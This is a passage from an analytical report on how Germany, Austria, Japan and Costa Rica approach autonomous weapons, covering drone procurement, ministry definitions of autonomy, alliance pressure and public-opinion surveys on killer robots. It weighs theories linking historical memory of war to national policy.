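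If soldiers use the drones this way, the drones are not autonomous weapons under the text that governments agreed in Geneva in September 2026, because a person chooses the specific target and the timing. Germany could therefore join the call for negotiations in September 2025 and approve the drones five months later without contradicting itself. But the drone already finds the target and steers itself into it, and it is physically able to do so without the operator's approval. An army that lost its radio links to jamming would be tempted to give that approval in advance.

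Opposition members from the far-right AfD asked in a written question what would happen when swarms grew too large for people to control. The German government replied in *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026) that no danger existed, because the Bundeswehr always follows the law and its rules of engagement. That does not explain how one person would supervise a swarm. Asked who is responsible if a software error leads to an attack on civilians, the government said only that this depends on the case.

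### The conditions parliament set

The contracts originally had options worth up to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark. The budget committee capped each supplier at €1 billion and told the ministry to report back before buying more, according to Defence Industry Europe's *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement*. The government can cancel a contract if the manufacturer fails the qualification tests.

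Nine months later, these conditions had limited firm orders to the munitions needed for testing, because the Bundestag had ruled out series purchases until a system qualifies, as Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports. Stark seems to have been more optimistic. In September it still referred to a €2.9 billion framework, but Großwald's *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade* (2026) found no basis for this framework in the Bundestag's record.

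None of the reported conditions on the funding concerns who or what selects a target. Members of parliament worried about money, reliability and the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. They had some reason to doubt the Virtus's reliability, since it had failed two live-fire trials in a row before the contracts, according to The Jerusalem Post. IMI, a German anti-militarist group, complained beforehand that there was hardly any political debate about whether to buy attack drones, only about whether they worked. The Bundestag could have made the funding conditional on a human decision before each attack, but it evidently trusted the ministry to keep humans making that decision.

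The German government has less control over weapons it exports. German-made drones are already in use in the war in Ukraine, and Bundesregierung's *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (2025) records a question in which AfD members wrote that a Helsing model needs neither radio nor GPS for steering. If a drone has no radio link, no one can approve a strike after launch. The government says it decides on sensitive exports case by case and considers the intended use, but it has announced no rule requiring buyers to keep a person involved in the decision to strike.

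### What the German ministry counts as an autonomous weapon

Germany's defence ministry (BMVg) put new rules on AI into force on 9 April 2026. A footnote in BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one designed primarily to use lethal force only against people. The weapon must also perceive, assess, decide, act rationally, evaluate and learn without any human influence or control. The ministry agreed this definition with the foreign ministry.

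Hardly any weapon would meet the definition. It excludes a drone that attacks tanks, because tanks are vehicles. It also excludes a drone that attacks riflemen if the drone's software does not learn during the mission or if an officer chose the search area. Germany no longer requires self-awareness, as its diplomats did in 2018, but its definition is still narrower than Japan's, which does not require the weapon to learn or to attack only people. If German diplomats used their country's definition in Geneva, the prohibition they have promised to seek would cover almost no weapons.

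The same rules are much better on human control. For any weapon with autonomous functions, people must set the limits of the mission, as France and Germany proposed in 2021. They must also understand how the weapon works and how its surroundings affect it, and be able to judge its reliability. They remain responsible for the decision to use it and for any violations. A commander who launched drones with the order "stop the shelling" would break these rules, regardless of how the drones are classified in the footnote. Germany's restraint therefore depends on how strictly the Bundeswehr applies these conditions, which outsiders will find hard to check.

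The ministry also tells its staff that the rules should enable responsible use of AI without significantly restricting or delaying it. It wants officials to weigh the risk of not using AI, because opponents may hand decisions to attack to machines, which would make the battlefield faster and deadlier for German soldiers. This argument rests on Germany's own view of its enemies, so the ministry would presumably make it without American encouragement.

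### The brigade in Lithuania and NATO's software

The 45th Panzer Brigade in Lithuania will be the first German unit to get loitering munitions, starting in 2027. The ministry expects the brigade to be fully operational by the end of that year. Lithuania borders Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so these soldiers could be fighting within hours of an invasion. The push for drones came partly from parliament, whose budget committee "ordered" strike drones for the brigade in 2025, according to Calibre Defence.

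A brigade in Lithuania will fight as part of NATO, which in 2025 bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for its operational headquarters. The system combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff identify possible targets.

For instance, the software might flag a Russian battery behind the border. Headquarters would pass the position to the brigade, and a German operator would launch an HX-2, whose software would identify a gun. The operator would still decide whether to strike, but everything they knew about the target would come from two programs, only one of them under German control. German rules require people to understand the weapon but do not clearly cover an ally's software that determines where it is sent.

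Germany's defence ministry tells staff to avoid closed, proprietary software where possible, so that the Bundeswehr keeps control of its data and can work without unwanted outside influence. This policy is hard to reconcile with relying on Palantir at NATO headquarters, though NATO's choice does not oblige Germany to buy the same product for its own forces.

The AfD members asked whether adopting American and British technical standards might undermine Germany's refusal of fully autonomous attacks. The government answered that NATO's principles for responsible use would keep law, ethics and technology aligned. Those principles include lawfulness, accountability and reliability, but they do not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, so they do not guarantee that Germany's refusal will hold.

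### Austria's air defence and the European funding rule

Austria's best-known purchases are for air defence. In 2024 it ordered 36 Skyranger gun turrets from Rheinmetall to shoot down drones and other aircraft at short range. Austria's proposals in Geneva would regulate guns of this kind but not ban them.

Austria also joined the European Sky Shield Initiative in 2023, a German-led scheme for buying air-defence systems together. Most of the other members belong to NATO. Austria and Switzerland, which joined at the same time, declared that they would take no part in international military conflicts. Buying missiles together is easy to reconcile with neutrality, but sharing radar data is harder, even if Austria keeps the decision to fire. An Austrian station that tracked a Russian missile on its way to Germany would be helping one side in a war.

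Austrian firms are more involved in drones than the army's purchases suggest. Schiebel makes the Camcopter, a small uncrewed helicopter that navies use for surveillance, and Rotax makes light aircraft engines. In 2020 Rotax's Canadian owner suspended deliveries to countries where it was unclear how the engines would be used, after Rotax engines turned up in Turkish drones that Azerbaijan was using against Armenian forces. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered those engine sales, because engines do not select targets.

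The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research in the EU, is subject to a firmer limit than any Austria has won in Geneva. Its 2021 regulation bars it from financing lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without the possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets. The rule is binding and applies equally to Austrian and German companies. It also includes the phrase "meaningful human control", which the General Assembly resolutions do not use.

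The rule has limited reach, though. Autonomous drones that attack tanks and research on defences against prohibited weapons can still get funding, and a government may pay for an excluded weapon from its national budget. The rule probably matters more to Austria than to Germany, because Austrian firms have a smaller home market. Austria's research funding agency and defence ministry have a joint calendar for firms preparing bids to the fund (FFG, 2026). Germany, by contrast, approved over €800 million for three loitering munitions in 2026 without needing EU money.

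### Costa Rica's police and American help

Costa Rica has no weapons programme. It relies on police, a coast guard and an air surveillance service, which it uses mostly against drug traffickers. The United States has given it patrol boats and training, and under a 1999 agreement American vessels join its coast guard on patrols. After a Russian-speaking criminal group paralysed several ministries with ransomware in 2022, the United States also gave it $25 million for cyber defence.

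In March 2026 Costa Rica joined the Shield of the Americas, a group of governments that the Trump administration brought together to fight drug cartels. President Trump presented it as a commitment to use military force, but Costa Rica has no military and can mainly contribute information, ports and police.

Costa Rica could become involved in killings just by sharing information. Since September 2025, American forces have been destroying boats that they say carry drugs. If a Costa Rican radar operator passed on a boat's position and an American drone sank it, Costa Rica would have helped choose the target without owning a weapon. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The 2004 ruling on Iraq suggests that a citizen could try to challenge such cooperation in court.

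American pressure has changed, or at least hardened, Costa Rican technology policy. In 2023 the government issued a decree that in practice kept the Chinese company Huawei out of the country's 5G networks. The United States strongly supported the decree, and in 2025 it cancelled the visas of several legislators who had opposed it. The government also had its own reasons to worry about network security after the ransomware attack. American influence has had no visible effect on Costa Rica's position on autonomous weapons. A month after the country joined the Shield of the Americas, its diplomat in New York was again asking for verifiable human control.

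### When pressure from allies worked

American demands are loudest on defence spending. NATO members agreed in 2014 to aim for defence budgets of 2 per cent of GDP, and Germany missed the target for years while three American presidents complained. Three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion fund for the Bundeswehr, and in 2024 Germany reached 2 per cent. NATO then set a target of 3.5 per cent for core defence by 2035, which Germany's government planned to reach by 2029. The timing suggests that fear of Russia did more than American complaints to raise German spending.

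It is less clear how far American pressure explains Japan's rising defence spending. The 2026 budget was the twelfth record in a row, so the rise began well before Trump's second term, although Naval News' *Japan Approves Record Defense Budget for Fiscal Year 2026* lists American calls for higher spending among the reasons. In 2025 Japan cancelled a meeting of the two countries' foreign and defence ministers after Washington reportedly asked it to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP. Yet that October, days before Trump visited Tokyo, Takaichi promised to reach 2 per cent two years early. Concern about China and North Korea can explain the rise, but the announcement seems to have been timed with Washington in mind.

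Shared data is a less visible tie between allies. Japan is buying American Tomahawk missiles and building its own long-range missiles, and it will depend heavily on American satellites and aircraft to find distant moving targets for them. Allies that share such information want assurance that it will be protected. Japan passed a strict secrecy law in 2013 partly for this reason, despite large protests.

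Technical standards can spread through the same cooperation without any pressure. Japan's defence ministry illustrates its AI checks with tools from the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit, presumably because they were free and ready to use. But it kept its own rule that a lethal weapon must not operate completely without people, which American policy has never contained. The United States has since suspended work on its declaration on military AI, one of the texts on which the Japanese ministry drew, so Japan may continue to follow the standards it borrowed after American interest in them has faded.

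Joint development gives partners more direct leverage, because one country's refusal to allow exports can block another's sales. Japan loosened its export rules for Britain and Italy, so the pressure in that case did not come from the United States. Germany, which builds the Eurofighter with Britain, Italy and Spain, held out longer. From 2018 it blocked a British sale of the aircraft to Saudi Arabia, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Britain objected for years, and Germany gave way only in January 2024, citing Saudi Arabia's role in shooting down missiles aimed at Israel. A country that jointly develops an autonomous drone could face the same demands to let its partners sell it.

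Countries that host allied forces often accept the equipment those forces bring. When Washington told Germany about the drone relay station at Ramstein, the defence ministry did not object. Hosts can still refuse, and so can countries that allied forces only need to cross. In 1999 Austria closed its airspace to NATO aircraft on their way to bomb Yugoslavia, because the Security Council had not authorised the war. Germany now also stations a brigade abroad, in Lithuania, where Russian tactics are an immediate problem for its soldiers. Parliament chose that brigade to receive Germany's first loitering munitions.

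Even the threat from Russia does not explain every change. In December 2020 the SPD refused to arm the Heron TP drones that Germany leases from Israel, though the army had wanted armed drones for years and the United States, Britain and France already had them. The SPD and its partners then agreed to armed drones in their coalition agreement of November 2021, three months before the invasion of Ukraine, to protect soldiers on missions abroad. The budget committee approved missiles for the Heron TP in April 2022 and cleared weapons for it again in November 2026, as Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026) reports. The war helped to turn a cautious promise about one type of drone into contracts for thousands of others. The SPD's Andreas Schwarz told Defense News, "We have to adapt to the realities that exist in the world".

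Germany set out its view of the Russian threat in the Bundeswehr's first military strategy, which the force's highest-ranking officer signed in April 2026. The BMVg published part of it as *Gesamtkonzeption militärische Verteidigung* (2026), under the motto "Responsibility for Europe". Germany responded to the war in Ukraine by buying attack drones, and in 2025 it called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Austria, which is further from Russia, has bought more air defence since 2022. Unlike Finland and Sweden, it has not applied to join NATO, and it still leads the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Fear of Russia changed what both countries bought, but neither turned against rules on autonomous weapons.

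## Historical memory in opinion surveys and scholarly case studies

In Geneva, diplomats from the four states hardly ever mention their own countries' wars. Memory of war could still matter at home, among voters who dislike autonomous weapons or officials who would never think of proposing them. For memory to explain the four states' policies, people in Japan or Germany would have to view these weapons differently from people elsewhere, and someone would have to carry their views into the ministries.

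### Three theories of postwar restraint

Political scientists have long argued about why Japan and West Germany, both rich and within reach of Soviet forces, did not rearm as fully as they could have. Thomas Berger argues, most fully in his 1998 book *Cultures of Antimilitarism*, that defeat discredited the armed forces in both countries. The politicians who rebuilt the two countries put that distrust into laws and party programmes, and later generations grew up with it. Many Japanese concluded that their own military had led them into disaster and needed watching, while West Germans worried more about nationalism and about acting alone, so they tied their new army to NATO.

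Hanns Maull, a German political scientist, called Germany and Japan "civilian powers" in 1990. In his account, a civilian power works with others to reach its goals, relies mainly on economic means, uses force only as a last resort and is willing to hand some authority to international institutions. A civilian power is not pacifist, because it may fight alongside its allies.

Jennifer Lind objected in 2004 that Japan had never been as restrained as these accounts suggest. Its navy and air force were among the strongest in the world. In her view, Japan left its defence to the United States whenever it could, and did more itself when the Soviet threat grew or American protection looked weaker.

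Berger, Maull and Lind were not writing about autonomous weapons, but their theories imply different responses to them. If Berger is right, Japanese and German voters should be unusually hostile to these weapons and remain so even if the threat changes. If Maull is right, both countries should want a treaty, because civilian powers prefer to limit force through binding rules. If Lind is right, Japan should avoid rules that constrain the United States, its protector, leave the new weapons to the Americans for as long as possible, and start buying them when China grows stronger or the United States becomes less reliable.

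Lind's theory fits Japan's record in Geneva better than Maull's does, while Maull's fits Germany's somewhat better. Japan's plan for thousands of coastal drones also looks like what Lind's theory predicts, although almost any theory would predict that a country will arm itself against a stronger neighbour. Opinion polls can test Berger's theory more directly than the others.

### Opposition in former Axis, Allied and neutral countries

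The polling company Ipsos asked people in many countries the same question three times between 2017 and the end of 2020. It described weapons that, unlike the drones of the time, would select and attack targets "without human intervention", and asked how people felt about their use in war. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) covers the last round, an online survey of 20,505 adults in 28 countries, including about 1,000 each in Germany and Japan. On average, 61 per cent opposed using such weapons and 21 per cent supported it.

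The table groups some of the national results in Human Rights Watch (2021) by each country's position in the Second World War. The averages give every country equal weight.

| Position in the war | Share opposed in 2020 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Axis | Hungary 70%, Germany 68%, Italy 59%, Japan 59% | 64% |
| Neutral for all or most of it | Sweden 76%, Turkey 73%, Spain 66%, Switzerland 60% | 69% |
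| Under German or Japanese occupation or rule | Norway 67%, Belgium 66%, Poland 65%, South Korea 65%, Netherlands 59%, France 47% | 62% |
| Allied and largely unoccupied | Australia 64%, Canada 60%, Britain 56%, United States 55% | 59% |

The countries in the first row don't stand out, as they should if guilt or defeat made people oppose these weapons. Sweden, which has not fought a war since 1814, had the highest opposition of all 28 countries. Opposition in Germany was well above that in the United States but level with Norway, and opposition in Japan was level with the Netherlands.

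Japan looks more distinctive if one counts supporters instead of opponents. In 2020, only about 12 per cent of Japanese respondents were in favour, while 29 per cent were unsure. Among Japanese respondents with an opinion, roughly 83 per cent were opposed, compared with about 75 per cent across all the countries. But the equivalent figure for the Netherlands, where many people were also unsure, was 80 per cent.

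The Japanese figure also changed a lot. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), only 48 per cent of Japanese respondents were opposed, compared with 72 per cent of Germans and 74 per cent of South Koreans. Two years later, opposition had risen by eleven points in Japan and fallen by nine in South Korea. The margin of error is about 3.5 points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for one of 500. Memory of the Second World War cannot have changed that much in two years, so many of these answers probably did not reflect firm convictions.

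In October 2019 YouGov asked people in ten European countries, including 2,047 in Germany, whether their country should work towards an international ban. Human Rights Watch (2019), whose campaign commissioned the survey, reported 73 per cent in favour overall. None of the ten governments was then working for a new treaty, and a few months later the Bundestag rejected the opposition's motions for a ban. The large majority for a ban evidently put little pressure on these governments, perhaps because few people vote on the issue.

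None of these polls covered Austria or Costa Rica, and neither did Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024). They therefore don't measure voters' opinions in the two countries whose governments call most plainly for a treaty. Switzerland's 60 per cent or Mexico's 66 per cent would be a poor substitute, since neighbouring countries often differ by ten points or more.

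### How little nationality explains

A newer survey separates autonomous weapons from other military AI. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, had 1,000 people in each of nine countries rate six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The nine included Germany but not Japan, Austria or Costa Rica. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average score fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain (3.89).

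Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI was between countries. The rest was between people in the same country, so knowing that someone is German does little to predict their answer. People who thought AI was good for society were much more supportive. People who accepted military force in general were also more supportive, but to a lesser degree.

Memory of war could shape that second attitude. A German who grew up hearing that war is never justified would count as a dove in this survey, and doves were less supportive. But Jungherr and colleagues did not ask where people's views of force came from, and people become doves in countries with very different histories.

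Germans, Italians, Spaniards and Finns who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. Moving from complete trust in Russia to none would raise a German's average score by about a quarter of a point. The pattern appears in countries with very different histories of war, which suggests a reaction to the present threat.

### Experiments on who controls the weapon

Most people dislike the idea of autonomous weapons, but ordinary polls describe these weapons only in the abstract. Researchers can learn what people are reacting to by running an experiment in which randomly assigned groups get different versions of the same story.

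Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, asked people in Japan to imagine directing a battle in an enemy city. If they sent soldiers, ten of their own side, 100 enemy fighters and 100 civilians would die. If they sent autonomous weapons, nobody on their side would die and the other side would lose 100 people in all. The researchers expected respondents to avoid the autonomous weapons, but found the opposite.

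This is less surprising given that the autonomous weapons also killed 110 fewer people. A more revealing second version replaced them with remote-controlled weapons, and respondents were no more willing to use these than weapons that chose their own targets. There was also some evidence that respondents were more willing to use autonomous weapons when Japan was the country under attack. If this held for Japanese people generally, it would weaken the claim that the public demands a human decision before each attack. However, the sample was small, because Arai and Matsumoto kept only 445 of 1,200 responses after checking for careless answers.

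For Germany, the closest test is an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reported in *Mind over Metal*, which also covered the United States, Brazil and China. The experiment varied what participants read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, warnings about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese participants supported autonomous weapons more than the others did. Germans did not stand out from Americans or Brazilians, although one would expect them to if their history had made them especially averse to such weapons.

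Public support for autonomous weapons may depend more on whether an enemy uses them than on what kind of enemy it is. In an American experiment published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support rose when people read that others were developing such weapons. Americans have no comparable memory of starting a war and losing it, so the experiment cannot show how Germans or Japanese would react. It does suggest that a majority against the weapons could shrink once Russia or China fielded them.

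A related experiment dealt with ordinary armed drones. In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, a survey firm showed 1,139 Germans an invented news story about al Qaeda bases in Yemen. Some read that Germany planned to attack with paratroopers, others that it planned to use drones. *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) found no significant difference in German support between the two versions, which is evidence against a particular German aversion to killing by remote control. In Poland, people preferred the drones. Support fell in Germany, Poland and Italy when the story added that drone strikes had often killed civilians.

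Alparone and colleagues chose Germany as an example of a country that has avoided fighting for its foreign policy goals since 1945. That description leaves out the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, in which German aircraft took part, and Germany's almost twenty years in Afghanistan. Germans in 2022 therefore had more recent wars to remember than the Second World War.

### Signs of pacifism in Japanese and German opinion

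Historical memory is easier to find in surveys when people can answer in their own words. In the winter of 2022–23, Bode, Huelss and colleagues surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States for *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024). One question asked what popular stories about AI in war leave out. Only Japanese respondents gave replies such as "I'm against war", and one mentioned the country's "Peace Constitution". These replies are the most direct evidence in any of these surveys of a link between postwar pacifism and views on autonomous weapons. The evidence is thin, however, because about 43 per cent of the Japanese respondents said only that they did not know, and the researchers sorted the replies by theme without measuring how common each theme was.

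Pacifism is much clearer in Japanese views on the use of force in general. In August 2024 UTokyo ROLES, a research programme at the University of Tokyo, surveyed 1,990 people. About 45 per cent agreed that Japan "must not use force under any circumstances", which, taken literally, would rule out defending the country against an invasion. In the same survey, about 60 per cent wanted a stronger alliance with the United States, a figure UTokyo ROLES reported when it repeated the question in February 2025. Since the two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, at least a few respondents apparently wanted Japan never to use force and also wanted closer ties with a country that would fight for it.

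Those respondents' views fit both Berger's theory and Lind's. People who distrust their own army have a good reason to leave the fighting to an ally, so memory may be part of why burden-passing is popular. The theories disagree mainly about what happens when the ally becomes less dependable. Berger would expect voters to resist a military build-up for years, while Lind would expect the government to begin one quickly.

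The best evidence of a lasting national difference in Germany comes from public opinion on arms exports. In *Cross-Country Differences in Citizens' Reactions to Arms Transfers*, Haggerty, Rudolph and Thurner (2026) had about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy choose between hypothetical export deals. Respondents in all five countries put moral considerations first, but Germans and Italians differed from the others in whether they considered security. This difference seemed to come from the country itself rather than the makeup of each sample, and the researchers attribute it to separate "strategic subcultures".

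That division matches the sides of the Second World War exactly, but it also matches the divisions between nuclear and non-nuclear powers and between permanent members of the UN Security Council and other countries. Britain and France have for decades seen themselves as global powers, which could explain the result without any influence from memories of the war.

### How memory could reach a ministry

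Survivors' organisations are the most obvious groups keeping historical memory alive. Nihon Hidankyo, which represents survivors of the atomic bombings, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024. It campaigns for nuclear disarmament, and Japan's votes on that issue show more sign of the influence of memory than its votes on autonomous weapons.

Scientists have acted more directly, by refusing to do military research. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, declared in 1950 that its members would not do research for war. It repeated the refusal in 1967 and reaffirmed both statements in 2017, after the defence ministry began funding work at universities. Many German universities have "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research. Such refusals can keep a laboratory from working on target recognition, but a ministry can still buy the finished product from a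 company, as Germany does, or from abroad, as Japan plans to.

Akimoto's *International Regulation of "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" (LAWS)* (2019) uses several theories of international relations to interpret Japan's parliamentary records and its statements in Geneva. He found that members of both governing and opposition parties spoke against autonomous weapons, and he connects their opposition to the antimilitarist culture that Berger describes. He also found that the government was unwilling to support a treaty because a ban might hold back AI for national defence.

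His dates make it possible to check how much influence those members had. Japanese ambassador Sano Toshio told the first expert meeting in May 2014 that Japan would not develop "fully autonomous" weapons. Nobody raised the subject in parliament until April 2015, so the pledge came from officials. In December 2017 Inoguchi Kuniko, a governing-party member and former disarmament ambassador, proposed a new CCW protocol to prohibit the weapons, but the government did not take up her idea.

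Komeito, then the junior party in the governing coalition, pressed hardest for regulation. The party grew out of a Buddhist movement and has long opposed nuclear weapons. On 11 March 2019 it asked the foreign minister to lead on regulation and suggested a political declaration or a code of conduct. Japan's working paper that month also preferred a non-binding outcome. On 4 April a Komeito member, Wakamatsu Kaneshige, argued that Japan should take the initiative because it was the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack.

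This was a clear appeal to memory by a member of the governing coalition, but it came after Japan had submitted its paper, and it asked for nothing that the paper ruled out. Komeito may have made officials more willing to repeat the pledge, but it did not ask them for a treaty or move them towards one. The party left the coalition in October 2025, and Japan's paper to the CCW the next month omitted the pledge. No public evidence connects the two events, though Komeito had by then lost whatever influence it had inside the government.

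By 2020, Rubner notes, all German parties agreed that no machine should end a human life without human involvement, but they still disagreed about whether Germany should demand a treaty.

In Austria and Costa Rica, historical memory is more likely to shape policy through the habits of foreign ministries than through public feeling. Alexander Kmentt, who leads Austria's work on autonomous weapons, earlier helped bring about the treaty banning nuclear weapons and wrote a book about it. Costa Rica was among the seven states behind the 2006 resolution that began the UN's work on an arms trade treaty, an idea that its former president Óscar Arias had promoted. Officials in both countries have therefore seen small states start treaties and finish them, which is a memory of successful diplomacy rather than of war.

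Researchers could test this by asking the diplomats. ACGO's *Geneva* (2026) reports that a team from the University of Halle gave delegations a questionnaire about their national positions at the expert group's March 2026 session and talked with Austrian and German representatives. Private answers would help only if the questions covered motives as well as positions, because a delegation can hold a position for several reasons.

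### The German debate over armed drones

Germany's long refusal to arm its drones is the clearest case of restraint affecting a weapon. The Bundeswehr had flown unarmed drones over Afghanistan since 2010. In 2014 the defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, rejected extrajudicial killings and promised that Germany would use armed drones only within the law and with the Bundestag's consent. The 2018 coalition agreement put off a decision on arming drones until parliament had debated the legal and ethical questions.

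The Bundestag held that debate in 2020. At hearings that the Christian Democrats organised, soldiers testified that they had watched attacks on German camps through a drone's camera, unable to help their comrades. Alparone and colleagues recount that the argument that armed drones would protect soldiers won wide support in parliament. In December the SPD, the junior coalition party, still refused to support armed drones. Its co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, said that the line between defending soldiers' lives and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin. The party's defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, resigned from that post in protest.

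German opponents of armed drones mostly talked about present concerns rather than the Second World War. They associated the drones with American targeted killings and feared that Germany would eventually adopt the same practice. They also feared breaking international law, which the Basic Law places above ordinary statutes. A Dutch or Canadian critic of American drone strikes could have made most of the same arguments. The war's legacy was in the rules the German opponents relied on, including the requirement for the Bundestag's consent, and perhaps in their readiness to suspect the worst of a new weapon.

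The SPD reversed its position within a year, once it had won an election and was about to lead a government. Berger's theory explains the years of delay better than this reversal, which came before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and without any other shock on that scale. Party politics explains the reversal more easily. A junior coalition partner risked little by refusing the drones before an election, but a chancellor's party would have been held responsible for the next attack on a German camp.

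### Opinion since the invasion of Ukraine

German opinion on defence has since changed considerably. TUM School of Management (2026) describes a "profound reorientation" in which Germans see Russia as a serious threat and support more troops, a civic service and closer European cooperation. It calls the shift durable, but a survey taken four years after the invasion of Ukraine cannot show that the shift will last. If the new attitudes fade along with the threat, the older culture may have survived.

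It is harder to say how far Germans have changed their minds about autonomous weapons. Torre News' *One in three Germans in favor of AI-controlled killer bots* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll of February 2026, one in three Germans favoured AI-controlled weapons over human decision-makers, and fewer than half thought that humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. This report is second-hand and has an eye-catching headline. The 2020 Ipsos poll also asked a different question, so the two results are compatible with a real change but cannot show how large it was.

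In Japan, repeated survey questions about arms exports give a better measure. In August 2023, 60.4 per cent of respondents opposed exporting lethal weapons and 16.5 per cent supported it. By March 2026, opposition had fallen to 48.2 per cent and support had risen to 27 per cent, according to Jiji Press' *48 Pct of Japanese Oppose Exporting Lethal Weapons* (2026). Within weeks, the government changed its rules to allow such exports in principle, although opponents still outnumbered supporters.

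Many Japanese have noticed the change. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun asked voters that spring whether the pacifist foundation of the constitution was being shaken, and only 14 per cent said it was not (Financial News, 2026). Among supporters of Takaichi's cabinet, 81 per cent said it was. It is unlikely that all of them meant this as criticism, since they supported the government responsible for the change.

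Reluctance to fight abroad has lasted better. Around the February 2026 election, Stanford researchers tested arguments for sending Japanese forces to Iran. APARC's *Energy Security Nudges Japanese Opinion on Military Deployment in Iran* reports that appeals to energy security raised support slightly, appeals to the alliance or to the law had no measurable effect, and most people remained opposed. If the Japanese government follows Washington on autonomous weapons, voter demand is probably not the reason. But drones that guard Japan's own islands don't require sending troops abroad, so this reluctance gives the government little reason to hesitate over buying them.
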